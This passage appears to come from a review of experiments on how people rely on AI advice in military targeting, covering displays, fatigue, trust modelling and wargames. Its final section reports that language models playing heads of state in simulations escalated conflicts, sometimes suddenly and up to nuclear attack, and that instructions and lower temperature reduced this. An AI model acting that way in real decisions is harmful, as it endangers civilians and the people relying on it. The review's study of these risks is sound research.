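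The regression also fits poorly with the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer, that education about AI protected the cadets. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), but the index had no detectable effect on following wrong advice. If education did protect the cadets, the index did not capture it. Other possible causes include military training in general, nationality (the civilians came from nine countries) and motivation. The cadets were volunteers from a required course who earned a little credit for finishing the survey, and fewer than half of those invited finished it.

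Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that it was still being tested, whereas civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. This response is sensible if such descriptions are accurate, but in the experiment the "well-tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. An officer who hears a similar claim from a supplier would need some way to check it.

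Following less advice can also make decisions worse. Collins's *Algorithm aversion* summarises a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues in which professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The cadets' independence helped them when the AI was wrong half the time, but could lead to missed engagements with a much better system.

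### When people can no longer see the evidence

People deferred to the machine far more often in a task that relied on memory. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

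Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the choice feel serious. Before the 12 trials, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice. When the robot introduced itself, it said it could make mistakes. Participants received no feedback on whether they or the robot had been right.

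When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58% of the time and the online participants 67%. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% among the online participants. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 20%, meaning percentage points. Relative to initial accuracy, the losses were 25% and 36%. The robot agreed in the other half of the trials, and participants almost never changed their answers then, so the loss over all trials was about 9 to 12 points.

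Online participants ended up doing worse than guessing because random advice does the most harm to people who know something. Their initial answers were right 65% of the time, so when the robot disagreed with them at random, it was right only about 35% of the time.

The participants may not have reasoned badly. Those who reversed their answers had rated their initial confidence at about 50 out of 100, and the online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who is unsure and believes that an adviser is better should usually take the advice. The participants' mistake was to believe that the robot was good at the task when they had little evidence beyond its introduction. A humanlike appearance and manner made only a small difference. Online participants reversed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talkative humanoid, and in 65% with a plain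 machine that gave its verdicts in a text box.

The experiments show that a person's approval provides little protection against the machine's mistakes when the person is uncertain, cannot look again and has no record of how often the machine is right. They cannot show whether people would have followed a stranger's advice just as often, because they included no human adviser.

In an Australian experiment, by contrast, participants could watch the scene for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a rifle, a handgun, a phone or a camera. The cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse, but the rules allowed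 this only after a positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Correct labels could have helped, because cadets made mistakes. In one series of clips, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on their own eyes, and that some may have ignored the labels because they were warned at the start that labels could be wrong.

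With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the higher-resolution version of the camera-and-rifle clips, the best estimate of the effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error included an increase of about half in the odds of a correct decision, compared with the average across the label conditions. If the labels had no effect, correct ones did not protect the person holding the camera, though wrong ones did no harm either.

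An operator studying a clear video feed is in much the same position as these cadets. A ship's crew tracking a distant drone by radar is more like Holbrook's participants, because the crew cannot check an identification by looking at the drone.

### A machine's word and a person's word

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human forecaster over a superior algorithm. Detecting it requires a comparison with human advice, because someone who ignores a machine's advice may ignore a person's too. The West Point experiment made this comparison and found little aversion. Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst, and any difference was slight and in the AI's favour.

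The best evidence of aversion to machine advice in a military setting comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. According to Shereshevsky, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

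*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the study's abstract, which describes the evidence of aversion as strong and contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. In a comment below it, a reader adds from the paper's tables that men, conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Approval therefore depended on more than the source of the recommendation, and two officers given the same recommendation may decide differently for reasons unrelated to the software.

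The study is large, and its participants are closer to real users than students or online volunteers are. But the difference in approval rates does not show whether participants were right to reject more of the machine's targets, because that depends on whether those targets were less sound than the human officers'.

People can also distrust a machine more than a human and still approve too many of its recommendations. Suppose half the strikes proposed by each deserve approval, and participants approve 80% of those from human officers and 70% of those from a machine. Participants would be showing aversion to the machine, but they would also be approving at least two-fifths of its bad proposals. The Israeli finding is therefore compatible with reports from Gaza of checks lasting under a minute. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes these checks to a likely mix of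 automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce targets.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a field study of 62 American cadets, found no difference between a robot assistant and a human one. The cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21.

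The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five options for how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. At one extreme, all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live, for a total of six million deaths. At the other, the reverse would happen, with four million deaths. After a cadet's first choice, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. After the second choice, it recommended minimising civilian deaths.

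After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%) changed their choice. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation, and 16 ended with their original choice. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between robot and human advisers.

The dilemma had no right answer, so following the advice was not an error. The advice may not have caused all the changes in the cadets' answers, because no group faced the question three times without a recommendation, and every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order. Some cadets may have changed their minds because the assistant raised a consideration they had overlooked. Tossell and colleagues found that very few cadets said they chose as they did because they were following the assistant's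 orders. Even so, the cadets moved easily in both directions, which is troubling for real decisions because an adviser could influence the outcome just by choosing which value to mention.

### Opinions about military AI

Attitude surveys measure trust, not reliance, so they are weaker evidence of whether people follow machine advice. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that some military samples trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. Giving a machine more autonomy had little effect on whether people thought it reliable, but it reduced how much they blamed a drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Operators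 who expect less blame may check less carefully, but a survey of the public cannot show whether they do.

Participants' opinions of machines matched their behaviour in some experiments but not in others. Holbrook's participants were more likely to defer to the robot if they thought it was intelligent. West Point cadets were more inclined than civilians to doubt that AI is more accurate than people, and they followed wrong advice less often. But in Tossell's experiment, some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the group advised by a robot changed their choices as often as the group advised by a human. An armed force that wants to know whether its officers rely too much on a system should give them wrong advice in an exercise and count how often they follow it.

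### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things under different conditions:

| Study | Could participants check the advice? | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly, in a few seconds | Any change of answer | 23% of rounds with advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the easier rounds | Changes to a wrong answer | 8% of wrong-advice trials for cadets, 18% for civilians |
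| Holbrook and colleagues | Only from memory | Reversals when a robot disagreed | 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, on video | Correct decisions to shoot or not | No significant effect of labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | More easily with detailed information | Approval of strikes | Lower when a machine was the source |
| Tossell and colleagues | No, the question was moral | Changes in a moral choice | 48% after the first advice |

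Whether participants could check the advice probably explains more of the difference in how often they followed it than any other factor. They followed it least when they could compare it with something in front of them, and most when they could not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their participants, their tasks and how they presented the adviser. An experiment could test the explanation directly by giving the same people the same advice and leaving the image on the screen in only half the trials.

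The studies also define "aversion" differently. In the Israeli study it means approving fewer strikes on a machine's advice than on a human's, while in the West Point study it means not changing an answer after receiving correct advice. The two results therefore cannot be averaged, and neither measure is quite the same as rejecting correct advice *because* a machine gave it. To detect that, researchers would need advice they know to be correct or incorrect, a human adviser for comparison, and participants whose first answer was wrong. The aircraft experiments have all three, so reanalysing their data could answer the question better than the published figures do.

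Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. The Israeli results fit this claim, because the gap between machine and human advice was widest when a strike would cause the most collateral damage. Holbrook's results fit it less well, because participants who had just seen pictures of children and of a drone strike's aftermath still deferred to a robot most of the time.

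Some apparent distrust of machines may be reluctance to kill civilians. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. In Tossell's study, every cadet who changed after the second recommendation moved towards sparing civilians, and about a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start. Distrust and reluctance both lead people to refuse a strike that a machine recommends. Researchers could separate the two motives by having the machine sometimes advise against a strike, because someone who distrusts the machine might overrule that advice, while someone reluctant to kill would agree with it.

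### Ten decisions at a desk

Each person in the aircraft experiments made ten identifications, and the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes. Holbrook's participants and the Australian cadets each made 12 decisions about targets. Tossell's cadets worked with their assistant for three months, but the researchers measured its influence on only one dilemma. None of these studies followed people through long shifts or hundreds of decisions, when a tired operator might stop checking the machine's advice or begin to ignore it after repeated false alarms.

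The advice was also wrong far more often than a good system's would be. In the aircraft experiments and Holbrook's, it was right only about half the time. People might be less ready for errors when they are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Multiplying the cadets' 8% by the expected number of errors from a real classifier would therefore give a misleading forecast. The true rate could be higher after months of good performance, or lower in a crew that had practised for failures.

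Dietvorst and colleagues' article is about people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Holbrook's participants never learned when the robot was wrong, and Horowitz and Kahn gave feedback only in the practice rounds, before the adviser appeared. A real crew would discover some of its system's failures and hear about others from colleagues. One shocking mistake might make the crew avoid a generally good system, while small errors that nobody noticed would not change its trust.

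The experiments also provide almost no evidence on how often people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In the West Point study, participants who received no advice could not revise their answers, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of error. It could be the deadlier kind for a ship's crew, since an incoming missile that the software has not flagged may get no attention.

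No participant in these experiments was in danger or could kill anyone. Fear might make people accept any advice or insist on seeing the evidence, and the experiments cannot show which. The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas an officer on a warship has colleagues, a commander and standing orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation and not from any individual's automation bias. They suggest testing this in laboratory experiments with whole teams.

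## Experiments on what the operator is shown

If people follow machine advice most readily when they cannot check it, a better display might help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling a machine's right advice from its wrong advice and acting on the difference. By that standard, a good display should lead people to accept more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong, or to reject more of the wrong without rejecting more of the right. If people accept more of both, the display has only made the machine more persuasive, though their overall score may still improve because most of the advice is right.

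### Showing how the machine reached its answer

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and conditions along the route, such as rain, changed these values. Each mission gave the three factors different weights. Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other. The Recommender was right in 75% of missions. In the rest, it had left out a route condition or miscalculated its effect.

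Every participant completed 100 missions with each of two displays. The sparse one was a table whose row heights showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each factor. The fuller one also marked which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor, and its bar charts showed a symbol for every condition counted and the amount it added or subtracted. If a condition appeared on the map but not in the chart, the participant could see that the Recommender had missed it. A tenth of the right recommendations contained harmless errors, so participants could not just reject every recommendation with a mistake in it.

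About half the participants also saw a label with each recommendation, stating how confident the Recommender was.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Missions decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Fuller | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| Sparse, with confidence label | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Fuller, with confidence label | 91% | 73% | 87% |

The last column follows from the other two, since 75 of every 100 recommendations were right. Without the label, participants rejected about 11 right recommendations per 100 missions with the sparser display and about 7 with the fuller one. They accepted about 7 wrong ones with either display. With the fuller display, they also decided about a second faster and reported a lighter workload and more trust.

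The fuller display therefore meets the standard, but only because it helped people accept right advice. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the display showed the mistakes. In practice missions without the Recommender, participants had chosen correctly 82% to 84% of the time, taking about 14 seconds per mission. With the sparse display, the Recommender saved them two or three seconds but did not make them more accurate.

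Participants may have missed the errors because a recommendation made them check less carefully. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students a similar task, with recommendations in half the missions. The students chose faster and more accurately with recommendations, but were worse at noticing when the system's information was wrong. Hiding the recommendation is not an obvious remedy, though, because the extra information improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

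Other studies have found the same mixture of benefit and risk. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that showing people more of a machine's workings greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but also made them depend on the machine more.

### Why the confidence label did not help

The label read either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and participants learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. In each 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones were right, so poor calibration cannot explain the result.

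Participants did respond to the label. When it read "highly confident", they accepted 91% of right recommendations and rejected 64% of wrong ones. When it read "somewhat confident", they accepted 87% of right recommendations and rejected 74% of wrong ones. The lower label made them more sceptical of both right and wrong recommendations, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The label also could not have helped these participants much. Suppose a person is right 83% of the time alone and makes mistakes that are independent of the Recommender's. Without the label, this person should keep their own answer whenever the two disagree, and will be right 83% of the time. With the label, they should follow the "highly confident" recommendations, which are right 90% of the time, and otherwise keep their own answer, which raises their accuracy to 86.5%. That gain of 3.5 points is the most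 they could expect from the two answers and the label, and a comparison of 67 people with 64 others could easily fail to detect a smaller gain.

Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the charts more closely, but the fuller display was no more helpful with the label than without it. The label gave the chance of a mistake but didn't show where the mistake was. They contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots who saw a system's changing confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, but no such simple rule works when the advice is right 60% of the time.

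A high confidence score can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Participants accepted 36% of the wrong recommendations marked "highly confident" and 26% of those marked "somewhat confident". A system working from an out-of-date record would give wrong recommendations with high confidence.

### Error rates and the age of the data

A display or briefing could tell operators how often the system raises false alarms, instead of scoring each recommendation. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. Software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It classified about 83% of the images correctly at both of its settings. At the strict setting, it raised false alarms in 12% of the images without a mine and missed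 22% of the mines. At the lenient setting, it raised false alarms in 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told only half the participants the setting and its false-alarm rate.

The informed group trusted the software more. They were about equally ready to report a mine at either setting, whereas the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the software raised more alarms. But knowing the rate did not make participants better at telling mines from other objects. Participants averaged 81% and 82% correct with the software. Without it, they scored 70% in their first block of images and 84% in a later one. Practice helped them far more than the software did, and participants using the software did no better than the software alone.

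The wording of the briefing may have limited its value. It gave the false-alarm rate as a percentage of "the trials", although the figures applied only to images without a mine. Across all images, the rates were half as high. An operator also needs to know the chance that a marked object is really a mine. In the experiment, that chance was 87% at the strict setting and 79% at the lenient one. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, it would be about 6% and 4% with the same software.

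A display can also show what a recommendation is based on. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) drew on an experiment where 16 people searched aerial images in the COBALT simulator. For each search, they could take directions from a machine, which answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The machine failed whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. The screen showed the age of the data, the number of sensors, or both.

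Lebiere and colleagues built simulated operators that closely matched these people's choices. In 100 searches with only the age on screen, the simulated operators called the commander about 28 times, about 15 of them unnecessarily. With both facts on screen, they called about 18 times, only three or four of them unnecessarily. Text and a graphic worked equally well. Even with both facts, the simulated operators chose the machine in about half the cases when it was wrong. As in the vehicle study, better information mainly stopped people from turning down good advice.

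The two facts together predicted every failure, so a written rule against using old or single-sensor data would have prevented them all. The simulated operators instead learned by comparing each case with similar past ones, and a 25-hour-old reading looks much like a 23-hour-old one. Real failures are rarely so predictable, but it makes little sense for engineers who know a firm limit to leave operators to discover it.

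### Agreement and explanations that persuade

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed.

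Participants followed the advice more often when the display showed that both sources agreed, whether or not the advice was correct, but their decisions did not change when it showed a conflict. Taking agreement as a good sign was a reasonable guess, but it was mistaken here. The failure to react to conflict is more worrying for a ship's crew, because it suggests that they may not pause when a display shows conflicting sensors.

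Written explanations also made participants follow both right and wrong advice more often. Their decisions became more accurate, but when advice is right three times in four, following it more often can by itself raise accuracy. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability, but they have not yet tested this.

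Explanations may work better when they make advice easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, whereas clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. It also cites evidence that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. The vehicle study's bar charts fit this account fairly well, since participants could compare them with the map. The Israeli strike-approval experiments also varied the amount of detail, but they cannot show whether this account is right because they measured only approval rates.

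Seeing any answer on the screen may also discourage people from waiting. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people given AI advice that was usually wrong almost never withheld an answer. They made more mistakes and felt more confident than without the AI. Rewarding accuracy made them somewhat more cautious, but still far less cautious than without the AI. A crew that would otherwise have held fire and looked again might behave the same way.

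### Doing worse than the algorithm alone

An operator working with a very accurate system may make more mistakes than the system would alone. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 American adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Unaided, participants were right 82.2% of the time. They then judged more pairs with help from a simulated face-recognition system, after learning that it was right 95% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 91.3%, still below the 95% they would have reached by accepting every answer the system gave.

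In the vehicle study, by contrast, participants outperformed an adviser that was 75% accurate. Checking advice and sometimes overruling it improves results when the adviser is mediocre but lowers accuracy when the adviser is very good. Participants who trusted the face-recognition system more also gained more from it, though greater trust in a poor system would have had the opposite effect.

Participants seemed to expect that they would not make full use of the advice. Although they knew the system's accuracy, 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score below 95% with its help. They also underestimated their unaided accuracy, putting it at 64% when it was 82%, and their general confidence in their ability was unrelated to their accuracy. Confidence still influences whether people take advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who disagreed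 with an AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own, but only 36% of the time when they were surest. Relying on confidence in this way is sound for people whose confidence matches their accuracy on the case at hand. Operators could learn how closely theirs matches from a record of their past decisions, but no display in these studies provided one.

A few participants in Carragher and colleagues' study got every answer right when aided by a 95% accurate system, so a person can improve on even a system that accurate. Selecting such people would require testing them with the system, because self-confidence would not identify them.

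### Cueing and tired operators

Most participants so far were students or online volunteers. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 American service members trained to find threats on the seabed. The service members searched long sonar recordings in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three sessions, software drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The other session had no circles and took place in the morning or early evening of the first day, when operators were alert.

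| | Alert, no cues | Alert, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Average time | 89 minutes | 103 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Confidence in false alarms (1–5) | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Trust in the cues (1–7) | – | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Cueing did not help operators who were alert to find more targets or tell targets from other objects, and there was weak evidence that it slowed them down. They accepted 27% of the wrong cues and rejected 22% of the right ones. Each recording contained only five main targets, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. However, the task was close to the operators' own job, and the cues were designed to resemble those of systems in military use.

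After a night without sleep, operators found as many targets as before but became more confident in their false alarms, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. The evidence for this increase is moderate. Their confidence in real detections hardly changed, so their ratings became a poorer guide to which detections were real. Commanders in this work use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object, so the error would affect even the decisions of commanders who had slept.

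Smith and colleagues ran no night session without cues, so they cannot tell whether the cues kept tired operators from performing worse. They doubt it, because operators in their earlier study also kept up their performance without cues. Every operator went through the late sessions in the same order, so repeated use of imperfect software could also explain the fall in trust. Although trust fell, operators kept accepting and rejecting cues at about the same rates.

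### Trust from one moment to the next

A display could adapt to its user if software could follow the user's trust as it changed. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors and report each rise or fall in their trust. They then fitted a rule of the form

next trust = a × current trust + b × P + g,

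where trust runs from 0 to 100 and P is positive when the robots have recently been finding survivors faster than a benchmark based on their longer record, and negative when slower. The numbers a, b and g differ between good and poor performance. For the largest group, 59% of participants, they were 0.997, 8.88 and 0.258 after good performance, and 0.998, 24.2 and 0.22 after poor performance.

Suppose a supervisor's trust is 60 and the robots do well, with P at 0.05 (a value chosen for illustration). Trust becomes

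0.997 × 60 + 8.88 × 0.05 + 0.258 = 60.52.

The robots then do equally badly, with P at −0.05, and trust falls to

0.998 × 60.52 − 24.2 × 0.05 + 0.22 = 59.41.

The failure lowered the supervisor's trust in the robots about twice as much as the success had raised it, so trust ended up lower than at the start.

For about a third of participants, the fitted value of b was negative, which would mean that better performance directly lowered their trust. More likely, something outside the rule was affecting their reports. The rule assumes that supervisors can see how well the machine is doing, but someone who approves strikes may never learn whether a label was right.

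Lebiere and colleagues simulated operators who store each experience as a set of cues, a choice and an outcome, and who estimate the machine's reliability from the experiences most like the present case. A memory four times as old counts half as much. The researchers then simulated an attack that made a tenth of the machine's otherwise good directions fail, reducing its reliability from 70% to about 63%. The simulated operators turned to the commander in 8 to 12 more searches out of every 100. An experiment would have to confirm this prediction about people.

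Sensors might track trust without interrupting the operator with questions. For *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and mouse clicks of 12 people who reviewed a machine's reports of troop movements. The participants rated their trust every 45 seconds, giving 2,304 ratings. A model built from these data accounted for about 64% of the variation in ratings on trials the researchers had held back, with a typical error of 13 points on a 100-point scale.

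That is a good result for a difficult measurement, but the held-back trials came from the same 12 people on the same days, and Rindfuss and colleagues have not tested the model on anyone new. The model also used participants' answers to background questionnaires, and some people were consistently trusting or distrustful, so part of its success may have come from identifying the participant. Each estimate required about 320 measurements, many from a cap of brain sensors that few crews would want to wear on watch. Even with a perfect estimate of the operator's trust, the software could not determine whether that trust was too high without also estimating its own reliability in the case at hand.

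### Choosing a display for a real crew

The evidence best supports showing the machine's reasoning in a form that operators can quickly compare with the original data. This should speed up decisions and lead operators to reject good advice less often. Showing the age and source of the data is promising, but the evidence comes from 16 people and simulations based on them. No experiment here tested a display that reveals when several confirmations come from one record, which would be the most useful version for a ship's crew. Confidence scores are worth showing only if they are calibrated in current conditions, and even then they may add little. Fluent explanations and signs of agreement need testing with wrong advice before anyone relies on them, because both can make errors more convincing.

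The vehicle studies apply only partly to military work. Their participants were about 20 years old on average, had no other task and learned after every mission whether they had been right. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally also found that transparency improves performance. They add that graded warnings have helped people who were busy with a second task, so a confidence label might help an overloaded officer more than it helped these students.

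As in the aircraft experiments, errors were also far more common than they would be with a good system. The Recommender gave participants 50 wrong recommendations to practise on in two hours. A navy could compare two displays more realistically by giving each to trained crews for several weeks and planting only a few errors.

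## Wargames and simulated crises

Wargames, unlike the display experiments, include an opponent who can react. People or computer programs play the sides in an imaginary conflict, and each side's moves change the situation for the other.

### People playing with uncrewed forces

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, asks whether the presence of a crew explains Russia's different responses. The two incidents also differed in other ways, so he ran wargames that varied only whether the aircraft had people aboard.

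In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, national security professionals had to plan a response after a rival shot down an American military aircraft. He randomly chose whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew, kept the rest of the scenario the same, and repeated the games several times with different players. Those who lost a drone escalated less, as he explains in War on the Rocks. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

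Lin-Greenberg had predicted this for two reasons. He expected players who lost a drone to see less need to weaken the rival or protect their country's reputation for resolve. He also expected them to be less angry, and so less willing to take risks for revenge. Wargames are well suited to studying such reasons because players have to argue for a plan in front of each other. He concludes that the games support his account.

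Lin-Greenberg accepts that governments may deploy drones more often than crewed aircraft. The games began with a shootdown, so they did not test whether the extra missions would outweigh the restraint players showed after losing a drone.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players could set how autonomous their systems were, and they used these settings to signal resolve, presumably because a threat is more believable when a machine will carry it out. The signal works only if the rival can tell which setting a system is on. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation.

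RAND also concludes that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found has this drawback because an enemy who expects little retaliation for shooting down a drone has less reason not to do it. RAND calls its report exploratory, and a single game cannot show whether slower machines would have led to escalation too.

Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution considered how American uncrewed craft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China rejects or breaks them. Their conclusion is informed opinion, since the game did not test whether the rules would prevent a collision.

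### Language models as heads of state

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues replaced the human players with language models. In each simulation, one of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, played eight nations for 14 simulated days. Every day it chose each nation's actions from 27 options, which ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

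All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. They tended to start arms races, and some of their escalation was sudden and hard to predict. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model without training on human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and developers reward the preferred ones.

These simulations had no human players, so they could not show whether human leaders with the same options would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison. In the study, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated the players. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, according to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne,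 2026). They also did not meaningfully reflect differences between opponents.

The models in both studies are now several generations old. A 2025 study by Jensen and colleagues tested seven somewhat newer models on 400 scenarios and found large differences between the models. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

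### Settings and instructions that reduced escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could make a model less escalatory. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each variation ten times. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation.

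Some variations changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. One addition listed five points from research on escalation, such as that adversaries may see offensive capabilities as threatening. Another told the model to write down, before acting, how it would balance its objectives while reducing the chance of unwanted reactions. The last told it to write about strategies for de-escalation.

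| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Five points about escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Write about balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter report statistically significant effects for temperature and for the de-escalation instruction. The lowest temperature and the instruction each cut violent escalation by more than 80%. The nations still became more hostile as the game went on, but less so. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 without changes, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

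Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but they were already rare without it. The unchanged model averaged 0.08 per nation per run, or about six across ten runs. If those all came from a single run, and one run in ten normally includes nuclear actions, there would be a 35% chance of seeing none in another ten runs even without the instruction.

Unsurprisingly, a model escalates less when told to think about de-escalation. The simulation also did not measure whether nations achieved their goals, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. The instruction to balance objectives and risk is closer to what a real staff would want, but its effect was half as large.

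Lowering the temperature is also only a partial remedy. It makes unlikely choices rarer, which helps when escalation is an unlikely choice but not when it is the model's most likely one. Jensen and colleagues found large differences between models even with the temperature at zero.

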